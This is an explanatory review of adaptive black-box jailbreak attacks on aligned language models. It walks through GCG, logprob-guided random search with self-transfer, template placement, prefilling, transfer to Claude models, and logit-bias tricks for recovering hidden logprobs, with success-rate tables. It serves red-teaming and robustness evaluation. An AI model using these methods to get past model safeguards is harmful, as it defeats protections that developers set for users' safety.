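# Adaptive black-box attacks on aligned language models: log-probabilities, prefilling and suffix limits

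## What adaptive black-box attacks are

An adaptive black-box attack is an attempt to make a language model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. It is called "black-box" because the attacker has no copy of the model and sees only what it sends back, and "adaptive" because the attacker uses those responses to tailor the next attempt to that particular model. Developers and researchers run such attacks themselves, which they call red-teaming, because a model that refuses every prompt on a published list may still comply once someone reworks a prompt to suit it.

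### Tokens, probabilities and refusals

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, units that are often a word or a piece of a word. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, describe the model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. To produce an answer, the software picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

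p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on the prompt and the part of the answer already generated. A token's log-probability, or logprob, is the logarithm of its probability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A logprob is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the token.

Suppose a bookshop runs a model trained never to give away the ending of a detective novel, and a customer asks who did it. One possible answer opens with "The culprit is", and its three tokens have probabilities of 0.02, 0.90 and 0.95 (all numbers here are invented). The probability of the whole opening is their product, about 0.017. The natural logarithms are −3.91, −0.11 and −0.05, which add up to −4.07. Nearly all of that sum comes from the first token, because the model seldom starts this way, but when it does, the other two tokens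 are very likely to follow.

Models learn to refuse late in their training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual sequence. The model first learns to predict the next token of a huge amount of internet text. Developers then fine-tune it on answers written by people, and finally reward it for the kind of answer that people prefer. In these later stages it learns to meet a harmful request with a refusal, typically an apology and a statement that it cannot help. The resulting model is aligned in the narrow sense used in this literature, meaning that it is generally helpful and trained to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training shifts probability from unwanted answers to refusals, but it doesn't necessarily remove the model's ability to write the unwanted ones. In the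 bookshop example, the spoiler's opening still has a probability of 2 in 100 after this training.

### The parts of an attack

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, define a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to get past a system's safeguards and elicit output it would normally refuse to give. For the bookshop, any input that elicits the murderer's name would count. A template is reusable text with a slot for the request, such as one that presents every question about a novel as part of a literature exam. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens that the attacker adds after the request. A search procedure selects the string for its effect on the response, and it often looks like gibberish to a human reader.

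In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's own answer, such as "The culprit is", and the model continues from there. This fixes y₁, y₂ and y₃ in the formula, so the small first factor no longer prevents the answer. A transfer attack is found on one model and used on another, as when a wrapper that worked on the bookshop's assistant also works on the library's.

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) defines a successful attack using a judge function, which takes the response and the original request and returns yes or no. The attacker tries to find an input for which the judge returns yes. The judge may be a person, a rule (such as checking whether the reply contains the culprit's name) or another language model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests for which the judge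 returns yes. For example, if an attack obtained spoilers for 12 out of 50 novels, its ASR would be 24%.

The accuracy of that percentage depends on the judge. Early work searched the reply for set phrases, but most researchers now use a language model as the judge. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that many such judges count any reply short of a refusal as a success, even when the content is harmless. Under such a judge, a bookshop model that names the wrong murderer would raise the ASR.

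### What the attacker can see

What an attacker can compute depends on what a query returns. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access.

With white-box access, the highest level, the attacker has the model's weights. They can compute p(y | x) for any answer, as well as gradients, which estimate how the logprob of a chosen answer would change if one input token were replaced by another. One backward pass gives these estimates for every position and every possible replacement. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that an attacker with the weights hardly needs a jailbreak, since they can fine-tune the refusals away. White-box attacks are still useful as a worst-case test and for developing attacks that transfer to closed models.

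At the next level down, the attacker can only send queries, but the service returns scores along with the text. Under Nasr and colleagues' definition, the attacker gets scores for all possible tokens, though an actual service may return fewer. The attacker has no gradients but can use the scores to compare two prompts precisely. Suppose a small change to a suffix raises the probability of the first token of the bookshop model's spoiler opening from 0.02 to 0.04. Both versions will nearly always draw a refusal, but the logprob has risen from −3.91 to −3.22, so a search procedure can keep the change and try the next one.

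An attacker who receives only text would see two refusals and learn almost nothing. They could sample many replies and count, but telling 2% from 4% with any confidence takes roughly a thousand replies to each version, and repeating the prompt won't help if the service always returns the most likely token. But a text reply can show more than whether the model refused. It may be a flat refusal, a partial answer with caveats or an answer to a different question, and a person or a second language model can use that difference to rewrite the prompt. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses this kind of attacker, which only needs to send prompts and read replies.

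The names for these levels of access vary. Jain and colleagues use "gray-box" when the model's parameters and the filters around it are secret, which others would call black-box. It is safer to check exactly what a query returns and what else the service lets users set. For example, a service may hide every logprob but still allow prefilling, where the user writes the start of the answer.

### Suffix search with gradients

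The best-known automated attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), published by Zou and colleagues in 2023, needed the highest level of access. The attacker chooses an affirmative opening for the answer because, as in the bookshop example, a model that begins by agreeing will probably continue to do so. The attack tries to minimise a loss, defined as the negative logprob of that opening given the request and the suffix. At every step, it uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements for each token of the suffix. It then draws a random batch of single-token swaps from these shortlists, runs the model on each, and adopts the swap with the lowest loss.

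*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits GCG with pioneering automated prompt finding, but an earlier method, AutoPrompt, already worked in much the same way. At each step, AutoPrompt chose one position in advance and tried replacements only there, whereas GCG considers all positions. This small difference greatly improved results on Vicuna, an open-weight model, which reproduced the target string exactly in 88% of 100 cases with GCG, against 25% with AutoPrompt.

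Zou and colleagues also optimised a single suffix over many requests and several open models, then tried it on commercial models whose internals they could not access. The transferred attacks reached success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. These figures are from 2023, and the models have long since been replaced. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still minimises the same sum of negative logprobs, with an added penalty for prompts that a detector would notice.

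A standard GCG search runs for 500 steps with 512 candidates each, which takes about 256,000 model evaluations to optimize a 20-token suffix. Jain and colleagues estimate that this is five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacking an image classifier takes.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack uses a fixed prompt, or a fixed set of prompts, whatever the target is and however it responds. The usual reference for adaptive attacks is *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), which defines them as attacks designed specifically to target a given defence. Work on language models extends the term to attacks fitted to a particular model, which is reasonable because refusal training is itself a defence.

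The stretched definition leaves a grey area. A GCG suffix copied from an old paper is static. A suffix freshly optimised with GCG on the target is fitted to the model, but it is not fitted to the defence if the developer has put a filter in front of the model and the search does not account for it. Nasr and colleagues do not count such generic runs as adaptive. Adaptation comes in degrees, so it is useful to know what the attacker in a test was allowed to adjust.

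Attackers adapt to a target model in three ways. They can try several prompt templates and use the one that works best on that model for every request, which takes few queries and no scores. They can also optimise against feedback by repeatedly proposing candidates, scoring them and building on the better ones. The score may be a logprob, a judge's verdict or a second model's rating of the reply. Finally, they can use a feature of the target's API, the interface through which programs reach the model. Prefilling is the main example, and attackers may need no search at all where a service permits it. Andriushchenko and colleagues used all three methods, in different combinations for different models.

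The MLCommons benchmark allows none of this. Maple and colleagues transformed 264 harmful requests with known jailbreak techniques and sent them to eight open-weight systems. The attacker controls only the prompt and has a single turn. Across the eleven techniques in the final analysis, attacks raised the average rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, possibly because they failed to interpret the transformed requests. The average is a fair summary of how known techniques perform overall, but it is a much poorer guide to what an attacker could achieve by trying the techniques on one system, dropping those that backfire and continuing with the best.

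### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers had met this problem before with adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier labels them wrongly. Many proposed defences did well in their developers' own tests. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine papers from one machine-learning conference that claimed robustness even against attackers with full access. Seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. Standard attacks stalled because they had no direction to follow, although the damaging images still existed. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks that got around this obstruction and broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

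One of the six resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues optimised over the whole range of random transformations instead of a few fixed ones, and accuracy fell to zero. The two remaining papers both trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and their claims held up under re-examination, so a strong adaptive test can also support a defence's claims.

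By Tramèr and colleagues' count, the share of defences whose designers tested them adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented thirteen recent defences, most of which had undergone some adaptive test. Often the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but each needed tuning by hand, and the team concluded that no automatic procedure could replace that work.

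Researchers working on language models then went back to fixed prompts. Nasr and colleagues, whose own adaptive attacks got past twelve published defences, report that evaluations often re-use collections of old jailbreak prompts or run generic algorithms such as GCG with little compute. They judge the state of evaluation to be worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. Part of the reason is that text cannot be adjusted in small continuous steps, so automated search is slow, and skilled people still outdo it. In 2023 Jain and colleagues found that this slow search made the usual adaptive attacks harder to mount on language models, and they left open whether the defences were stronger or the search algorithms were weak.

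The habit persists, though some authors now state what their tests cover. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) proposes a defence that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. It tests the defence on fixed attack instances and does not claim robustness against an attacker who knows the rewriting rule. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports two sets of results. Its training method cut the ASR against Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, from 62.6% to 0.0% on fixed templates. For the other set, the researchers trained a new attacker from scratch against each defended model.

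## The 2024 experiments that adapted one simple method to each model

In 2024 Andriushchenko and two colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL adapted one simple attack to each model until it worked. They tried it on 21 models, some with public weights and some available only through a company's API. They reported a success rate of "nearly 100%" in a workshop version of the paper, and 100% for most of the models in the final version, from 2025. Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates are for an older generation. The experiments are still useful because the researchers built up the attack one part at a time and reported the results of each stage.

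### The requests, the judge and the rules

The test set was 50 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions that Zou and colleagues released with GCG. The selection came from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1, for a refusal or an irrelevant answer, to 10, for a reply that fully broke the rules and answered the request comprehensively. Only a rating of 10 counted as a success. The researchers also read the replies and found many false positives only for Claude 2.1.

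The experiments used default system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, on every model except Claude. The Llama models ran with a safety prompt that tells them to avoid harmful content, which makes them harder to jailbreak.

The researchers adapted the attack to each model, but they used the same template for all 50 requests to that model. A program then searched for a separate suffix for each request, using the same procedure every time. In the bookshop example, the attacker would write one wrapper for the assistant, and the program would find a suffix for each novel.

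### The template and the random search

The full prompt contains a set of rules, the request and the suffix, in that order. The rules specify how the model should open and phrase its reply. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote them by hand and tuned them one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that returned logprobs. After each change they checked the logprob of the word they wanted the reply to start with, and so learned which rules helped.

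The suffix comes from random search, a general optimisation technique from the 1960s that the three researchers had already used against image classifiers. The search begins with 25 tokens of filler, a length that the team found to be close to the best. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Choose a random position in the suffix.
2. Replace a few adjacent tokens there with tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary.
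3. Run the model once and read the logprob of the target token, the first word of the desired reply.
4. Keep the change if that logprob is higher than the best so far, and otherwise undo it.

If x is the request in its template, t the target token, s the best suffix so far and s′ the altered one, the rule for keeping a change is

log p(t | x, s′) > log p(t | x, s)

A preset schedule sets the number of tokens changed at once, which works like a step size. The researchers allowed up to 10,000 iterations and up to 10 fresh starts per request, though one start was usually enough.

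GCG raises the probability of an entire affirmative opening, but random search targets only the first token, which accounted for nearly all of the opening's improbability in the bookshop example. Random search also needs no gradients and tries one random change per iteration, so a full run takes 10,000 model evaluations, compared with about 256,000 for GCG.

Suppose the target is the bookshop's assistant and the attacker wants a reply that opens with "The culprit is". The target token is "The", which has a probability of 0.02 with the filler suffix. The numbers in this table are invented.

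| Iteration | Suffix tokens replaced | Logprob of "The" | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | −3.91 | 0.020 | |
| 1 | 7 to 10 | −4.20 | 0.015 | undo |
| 2 | 15 to 18 | −3.22 | 0.040 | keep |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | −2.53 | 0.080 | keep |

Iteration 3 starts from the suffix that iteration 2 produced, and nothing from iteration 1 remains. The probability of the spoiler's first word has quadrupled, but the assistant would still refuse more than nine times out of ten.

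A request that the model refuses firmly starts from a much lower logprob, and the search may run out of iterations before the reply changes. To address this, the team used self-transfer. They first ran the search on an easier request, whose target token already had a higher logprob, and then used the resulting suffix in place of the filler on harder requests. Suppose the assistant refuses more firmly to reveal the ending of a second novel, so that "The" starts at −9.21, a probability of 1 in 10,000. With the finished suffix from the first novel, it might start at −2.30, or 1 in 10, and the search would continue from there (these numbers are invented too). A suffix made for one request on one model often worked on others, or at least gave the search a good starting point.

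### Results on open-weight and GPT models

The table gives the success rates that Andriushchenko and colleagues report for their standard template, alone and with the later stages added. A dash means they list no figure for that combination. The numbers in the model names are sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | Template alone | With random search | With random search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
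| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 0% | – | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | 0% | – | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| R2D2-7B | 8% | – | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | – | – |

Llama-2-Chat-7B, a model from Meta with a reputation for resisting jailbreaks, shows the stages most clearly. The template alone failed on all 50 requests, the search succeeded on about half, and self-transfer succeeded on the rest. The researchers report the search's success rate as 50% in their table and 48% in their text, a difference of one request. The template also failed on every request with Llama-3-Instruct-8B, Meta's newer model, but the search succeeded without self-transfer. On Google's Gemma-7B, the template succeeded on 10 requests, the search raised this to 42, and self-transfer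 raised it to 50.

Self-transfer also saved time. On Llama-3-Instruct-8B, 4,000 iterations took 20.9 minutes on a single A100, a data-centre graphics chip. With self-transfer, fewer than one request in ten needed that many. Most needed fewer than 200, or about a minute, and the whole experiment took no more than a few hours. In *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 18 attack methods on 33 models, a single GCG prompt against a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes to produce on the same kind of chip. An attacker with modest equipment could therefore rerun the self-transfer search for every new model.

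OpenAI had added logprobs to its API in December 2023, which let the team run the same search on models whose weights they couldn't see. The API returned logprobs for only the 20 most likely tokens, but the template usually brought the target token into that list. Identical queries could return slightly different values, which made the search less efficient but didn't stop it.

GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with all 50 requests under the template alone, with no search. The researchers had tuned the template on this model before the test, so the result still depended on adaptation. On GPT-4 Turbo, the same template succeeded on 14 requests, and search with self-transfer raised this to 48.

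The standard template failed on every request to GPT-4o, and adding random search helped little. The researchers then rewrote the template by hand for this model, using the logprobs on a single example request as a guide, and split the text between the system prompt and the user's message. The new template had a 72% success rate alone and 100% with random search and self-transfer.

### R2D2 and the limits of training against one attack

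The full standard method failed on only one model in the table, R2D2. Mazeika and colleagues had built it by adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks that are constantly updated against it. They fine-tuned an open-weight model, Mistral 7B, with a pool of 180 attack prompts. In each of 500 rounds, they drew eight prompts from the pool and ran five steps of GCG to strengthen them against the current model. They then adjusted the model's weights to make the affirmative opening less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. Each round also included ordinary training on helpful conversations so that the model stayed useful. Every 50 rounds, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

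The training worked well against GCG, the attack it used. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to R2D2, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-Chat-7B in the same comparison. Mazeika and colleagues found less improvement against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, and suggested that training on several kinds of attack might be necessary.

Andriushchenko and colleagues first tried their standard method on R2D2. The template succeeded on 4 of the 50 requests, and random search with self-transfer on 6. On those results alone, R2D2 would have ranked as the most robust open-weight model in the study by a wide margin. The researchers reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts of one particular shape, a request followed by an optimised suffix. They therefore wrote a new template that gives the model an example of a compliant answer to imitate, a technique known as in-context learning. This template alone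 succeeded on 45 requests, or 90%. Adding random search, now aimed at a different first word to suit the new format, raised the rate to 100%.

The in-context template exploited a weakness specific to R2D2, so it is less effective on other models, including Llama-2-Chat. Finding that weakness took some knowledge of how Mazeika and colleagues had trained the model and a guess about what the training had left out, neither of which was part of the search algorithm.

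### Transfer to Claude models

Anthropic's API did not return logprobs, so the team could not run random search on Claude. Instead they optimised a suffix on GPT-4 and used it on Claude together with their template. They set the temperature to one so that repeated attempts would produce different replies, and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked.

The next table compares four set-ups. The first has no suffix in the prompt, and the other three include the suffix from GPT-4. "Split" means the rules went into the system prompt and the rest into the user's message.

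| Model | No suffix, split, 1 attempt | Suffix, user message only, 1 attempt | Suffix, split, 1 attempt | Suffix, split, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 70% | 0% | 40% | 54% |
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 2% | 90% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 4% | 68% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 86% | 70% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
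| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 78% | 96% | 96% |

With up to 100 attempts per request, transfer from GPT-4 succeeded on every request with Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, on 54% with Claude Instant 1.2, and on none with Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus. The researchers then tried prefilling on Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus, and it worked on both.

The suffix accounts for only part of the attacks' success. It raised the single-attempt success rate from 0% to 68% on Claude 3 Haiku and from 2% to 70% on Claude 3 Sonnet. It made no difference on Claude 2.0, where the template already reached 92% without it, and on Claude Instant 1.2 the rate was lower with the suffix than without. Reporting a single "transfer" figure for Claude 2.0 would therefore suggest that a suffix found on GPT-4 had broken the model, when a hand-written template in the right place was enough.

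The placement of the text could matter more than its content. Moving the rules from the user's message to the system prompt raised the single-attempt success rate on Claude 2.0 from 2% to 90%, but lowered it on Claude 3 Sonnet from 86% to 70%. The result on one model did not predict the result on the other, which is a good reason to try both placements.

The success rates also depend on how many attempts are allowed. When the attack was placed entirely in the user's message, Claude 2.0 complied with 2% of requests on the first attempt and 48% within 100 attempts. The first figure describes the risk from someone who tries once, and the second describes the risk from someone who keeps trying. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer et al., 2025) lists confusing single-trial with many-trial attacks among the common faults of safety evaluations.

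### How well the results support the claim about adaptation

Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that "adaptivity is crucial" when testing a model's robustness. Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks, because much of the table doesn't measure adaptivity. In an appendix they apply Tramèr and colleagues' definition strictly, so random search with a fixed template does not count as adaptive. Under that definition, the rise from 0% to 100% on Llama-2-Chat-7B shows the value of optimisation and a good starting point. The evidence for strict adaptivity comes from cases where the researchers changed the template, the placement of the text or the whole method after a failure.

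The R2D2 result is the clearest of these. Switching from one template to another, without any search, raised the attack success rate from 8% to 90%. The same template was weaker on Llama-2-Chat, so the researchers had probably not just found a better prompt for all models. The GPT-4o result is harder to interpret because the wording and the division of text between the system prompt and the user's message changed together. The Claude results show that changing this division can have a large effect by itself.

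A later comparison by another team supports the same conclusion. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) lists a success rate of 100% for the template with random search on Llama-3-8B, but 0% on Llama-3-8B-RR, a version of the same model with an added defence. On the defended version, PAIR, which rewrites the prompt in ordinary language, reached 22%, and the paper's own method reached 44%. The defence stopped the template with random search much better than it stopped the other two attacks, so a tester who knew only the 0% result would have overrated it.

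Andriushchenko and colleagues met a similar limit when their template and random search did not work against Llama-2-Chat-7B behind SmoothLLM, a defence that queries the model with several randomly altered copies of the prompt. They wrote that a new adaptive attack would be needed and left it to future work. The study therefore shows that the models were vulnerable as their developers supplied them, but not that adaptation would defeat every defence placed around them.

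#### Human effort

The researchers call their attacks simple because the algorithm needs no gradients, no second language model to write the prompts and no multi-turn conversation. But someone still had to write the rules, tune them one by one, rewrite them for GPT-4o and guess what R2D2 had not learned. The success rates depend on this work as well as the search, so another team using the same algorithm might have done worse or better on a new model.

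This makes comparisons with automatic attacks awkward. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares popular hand-written jailbreaks with PAIR and GCG, but cautions that the comparison is not necessarily fair, because picking the most successful human prompts introduces a strong selection bias. The same applies to a template refined over many rounds of tuning. Most of the published comparisons used standard settings for PAIR and GCG, and the gap might have been smaller if their users had spent as long adjusting them to each model. The experiments can't separate the benefit of adapting an attack to its target from the benefit of putting more work into it.

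This distinction matters for anyone who wants to automate the test, because people did the decisive step on GPT-4o and R2D2 by hand. It may not matter much to a developer, since a real attacker can also do this work.

#### Baselines from other papers

Andriushchenko and colleagues compare their results with the best earlier ones, and mark many of those as coming from different requests and sometimes a different judge. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the reply passed to a simple phrase-matching judge could alone change the ASR by up to 30%, and for that reason called comparisons across papers "effectively meaningless".

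Published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-Chat-7B differ widely, even though the attack and the model are nominally the same. The 2024 study's table of baselines gives 54%, credited to *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, the paper that introduced PAIR. A revised version of that paper, using a different set of requests, gives 2%. Mazeika and colleagues measured 31.8%.

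Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) give a fairer comparison in *JailbreakBench*. They applied four attacks to the same 100 requests and judged all the results with Llama-3-70B. The adapted attack in the last row is the template with random search and self-transfer. The fixed-template attack uses a popular role-play prompt from a public website.

| Attack | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-Chat-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
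|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Adapted attack | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

The adapted attack still did better than the fixed template on three of the four models. The two did equally well on the fourth, Vicuna, which was already weak. The success rates were also lower than the 96% to 100% in the original study, partly because the judge was stricter than the one used to decide when to stop each search.

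The Llama-2 column also suggests that the hand-written template helped more than its own score implies. The template alone scored 0% on this model in the original study, but combined with search and self-transfer it reached 90%. GCG, which adds an optimised suffix to the bare request, reached 3%. A template can considerably raise the logprob of the target word without changing the reply, which gives the search a better starting point. Self-transfer also accounts for some of the difference, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

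Three details weaken the contrast. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably blocked the fixed template because it was so well known, and a less familiar one might have done better. GCG cannot run on a closed model, so its figures for the two GPT models come from suffixes optimised on Vicuna. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion are among the benchmark's authors, so the comparison is better controlled but not independent.

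High success rates were also possible without logprobs or suffixes. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, rewrote harmful requests using persuasion techniques from social science and reported an ASR above 92% on Llama-2-Chat-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 within ten trials. With a single trial, the rate on Llama-2-Chat-7B was 46%, and the method failed completely on Claude 2.0. This fits Andriushchenko and colleagues' conclusion that no single approach worked well enough on every model and that testers should try several.

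#### Fifty requests

Each of the 50 requests counts for two percentage points. If they were a random sample of all harmful requests, 50 successes would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 94%, at 95% confidence, and 25 successes with anything from roughly 36% to 64%. Large differences, such as 8% against 90% on R2D2, are far too big to be chance. The difference between 96% on GPT-4 Turbo and 100% on GPT-4o is only two requests and could easily be chance.

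The requests were not a random sample, and they do not represent serious misuse very well. One of Mazeika's team searched Google for 20 randomly chosen AdvBench behaviours and easily found half of them. So a reply that earns a 10 from the judge may give an attacker little more than a search engine would.

How much the small sample matters depends on the claim. Andriushchenko and colleagues set out to show that a working prompt exists for each request, and each success proves this for that request. They did not hold back any requests for a final test, which would be a serious flaw if they were studying how well a suffix generalises. They add that a rate below 100% is always open to doubt, because a better attack might raise it. The first R2D2 result, 12%, was such a rate. The small sample is a bigger problem for ranking attacks or models against each other, which is how later work has often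 used it. *For Research Purpose Only*, a jailbreak paper from November 2026, still reports results on 50 AdvBench requests, although it adds a second judge and 80 requests from HarmBench.

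## Experiments on what log-probabilities give an attacker

The random search in the previous section relied only on the logprob of the first word of the desired reply. It could not have relied on the text of the replies, because for most of a search every reply is a refusal.

### Ranking two refusals

For the bookshop's second novel, the spoiler's first word, "The", has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If a change to the suffix doubles this to 2 in 10,000 (the numbers are invented), the logprob rises from −9.21 to −8.52, and two queries are enough to see the difference. Detecting it from text alone would take about 235,000 replies to each version, compared with about a thousand for telling 2% from 4%. Twelve such doublings would bring the probability to about 0.41, and the assistant's most likely reply could still be a refusal.

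In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) measured how much this feedback adds. Their task was harder than an ordinary jailbreak because the target had to reproduce a particular harmful string exactly. The target was a 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, and the helper was a 13-billion-parameter version. Suffixes optimised on the helper alone never worked on the target. When the attack used the helper only to shortlist candidates and chose among them using the target's scores, it succeeded on 38.8% of the strings. Both attacks used the same two models, so the target's scores probably account for most of the difference.

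Log-probability scores also let an attacker compare candidates with less computation. An attacker who relies on text has to wait for a full reply and then pass it to a judge. *FlashRT* (2026), a paper on speeding up red-teaming, scores candidates by the logprob of a known target answer and generates full replies only for the highest-scoring ones.

### When the list of scores is incomplete

If the target word is missing from OpenAI's list of 20 tokens, the attacker learns only that its logprob is no higher than the lowest one shown. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses logprobs to detect unannounced changes to models, and substitutes that lowest value for any missing logprob.

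Suppose the twentieth and last token on the bookshop's list has a logprob of −8.50 (also invented). "The" is missing from the list at −9.21, and still missing after a change raises it to −8.60. The attacker again can't tell the two prompts apart, and has to search at random until a change lifts the word onto the list.

Andriushchenko and colleagues call the limit "not critical" because their template usually got the target word onto the list of 20. *TASO* (2025), an attack that alternates between improving the template and the suffix, used the same kind of search on GPT models, and its optimised template also got the target word onto the list fairly easily. Both attacks therefore needed a good template before the scores became useful. The limit is mainly an obstacle at the start of a search, and a bigger one for an attacker who begins with a request without a template.

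### When the scores are noisy

Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, with a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero, which makes a model choose its most likely token. The logprobs of the first token still varied. Chauvin and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 with a single letter over two weeks and also saw variation, with each token's logprob fluctuating around an average.

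Setting the temperature to zero doesn't stop the scores from changing, because temperature only affects how the software picks a token from them. A service processes many users' requests in batches. The other requests in a batch can change the order of the arithmetic, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. Successive requests may also go to different machines.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured this noise on open-weight models by running each test prompt 50 times alongside other requests. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied the most, and those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. Larger batches produced more noise.

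Noise affects the search from its first step, even for an attacker who starts at a probability of 1 in 10,000, because the search compares logprobs. Fu and colleagues found that the logits, the raw scores from which the software computes probabilities, varied by similar amounts at every level of probability. For an unlikely token, nearly all of that variation carries over into the logprob.

Random search keeps a change if its score beats the best so far, so noise can make it accept a worse suffix or reject a better one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the current suffix has a true logprob of −3.22 and readings can be off by 0.2 in either direction. A slightly worse candidate, at −3.30, reads −3.12, so the search keeps it and records −3.12 as the score to beat. The next candidate is a real improvement, at −3.15, but the search rejects it even though the reading is accurate. Because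 the search keeps the highest reading, the recorded score drifts above the suffix's true score, and small improvements become harder to accept. Large ones still get through, which may be why the search reached 96% on GPT-4 Turbo despite the noise.

Averaging repeated readings reduces the random error. With ten readings from each version of a model, Chauvin and colleagues could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. For an attacker, averaging ten readings per candidate would cut the error to about a third but multiply the number of queries by ten.

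Lucky readings also inflate reported success rates when the judge is noisy. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four black-box attacks, including PAIR, on open-weight models. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, and PAIR's fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so the judge's randomness had caused it. Requiring ten harmful verdicts before accepting a prompt during the attack recovered 12 to 30 points. Some of these tests used only ten requests, so the effect sizes are rough.

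### The logit-bias episode

Two attacks published in February 2024 got around limits on the logprobs that OpenAI's API returned. At the time, the API gave only the top five logprobs, and it had stopped giving logprobs for user-supplied text around September 2023. An attacker therefore had no direct way to score a target answer that the model was unlikely to write. Both attacks used the API's logit-bias parameter, which lets a user add a constant to the logit of a chosen token, for instance to encourage or ban a word.

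Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, solved this by sending each query twice, the second time with a large bias on the target token. The bias pushed the token onto the list, and a little arithmetic then removed its effect. If t is the target token, r the most likely token in the normal query, b the bias and p′ a probability in the biased query, then

log p(t) = log p′(t) − log p′(r) + log p(r) − b

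In the bookshop example, the most likely first word is "I", the start of a refusal, with a logprob of −0.051. With a bias of 10 on "The", the second query might return −0.374 for "The" and −1.215 for "I" (invented numbers). The formula then gives the hidden logprob of "The" as −0.374 + 1.215 − 0.051 − 10 = −9.21.

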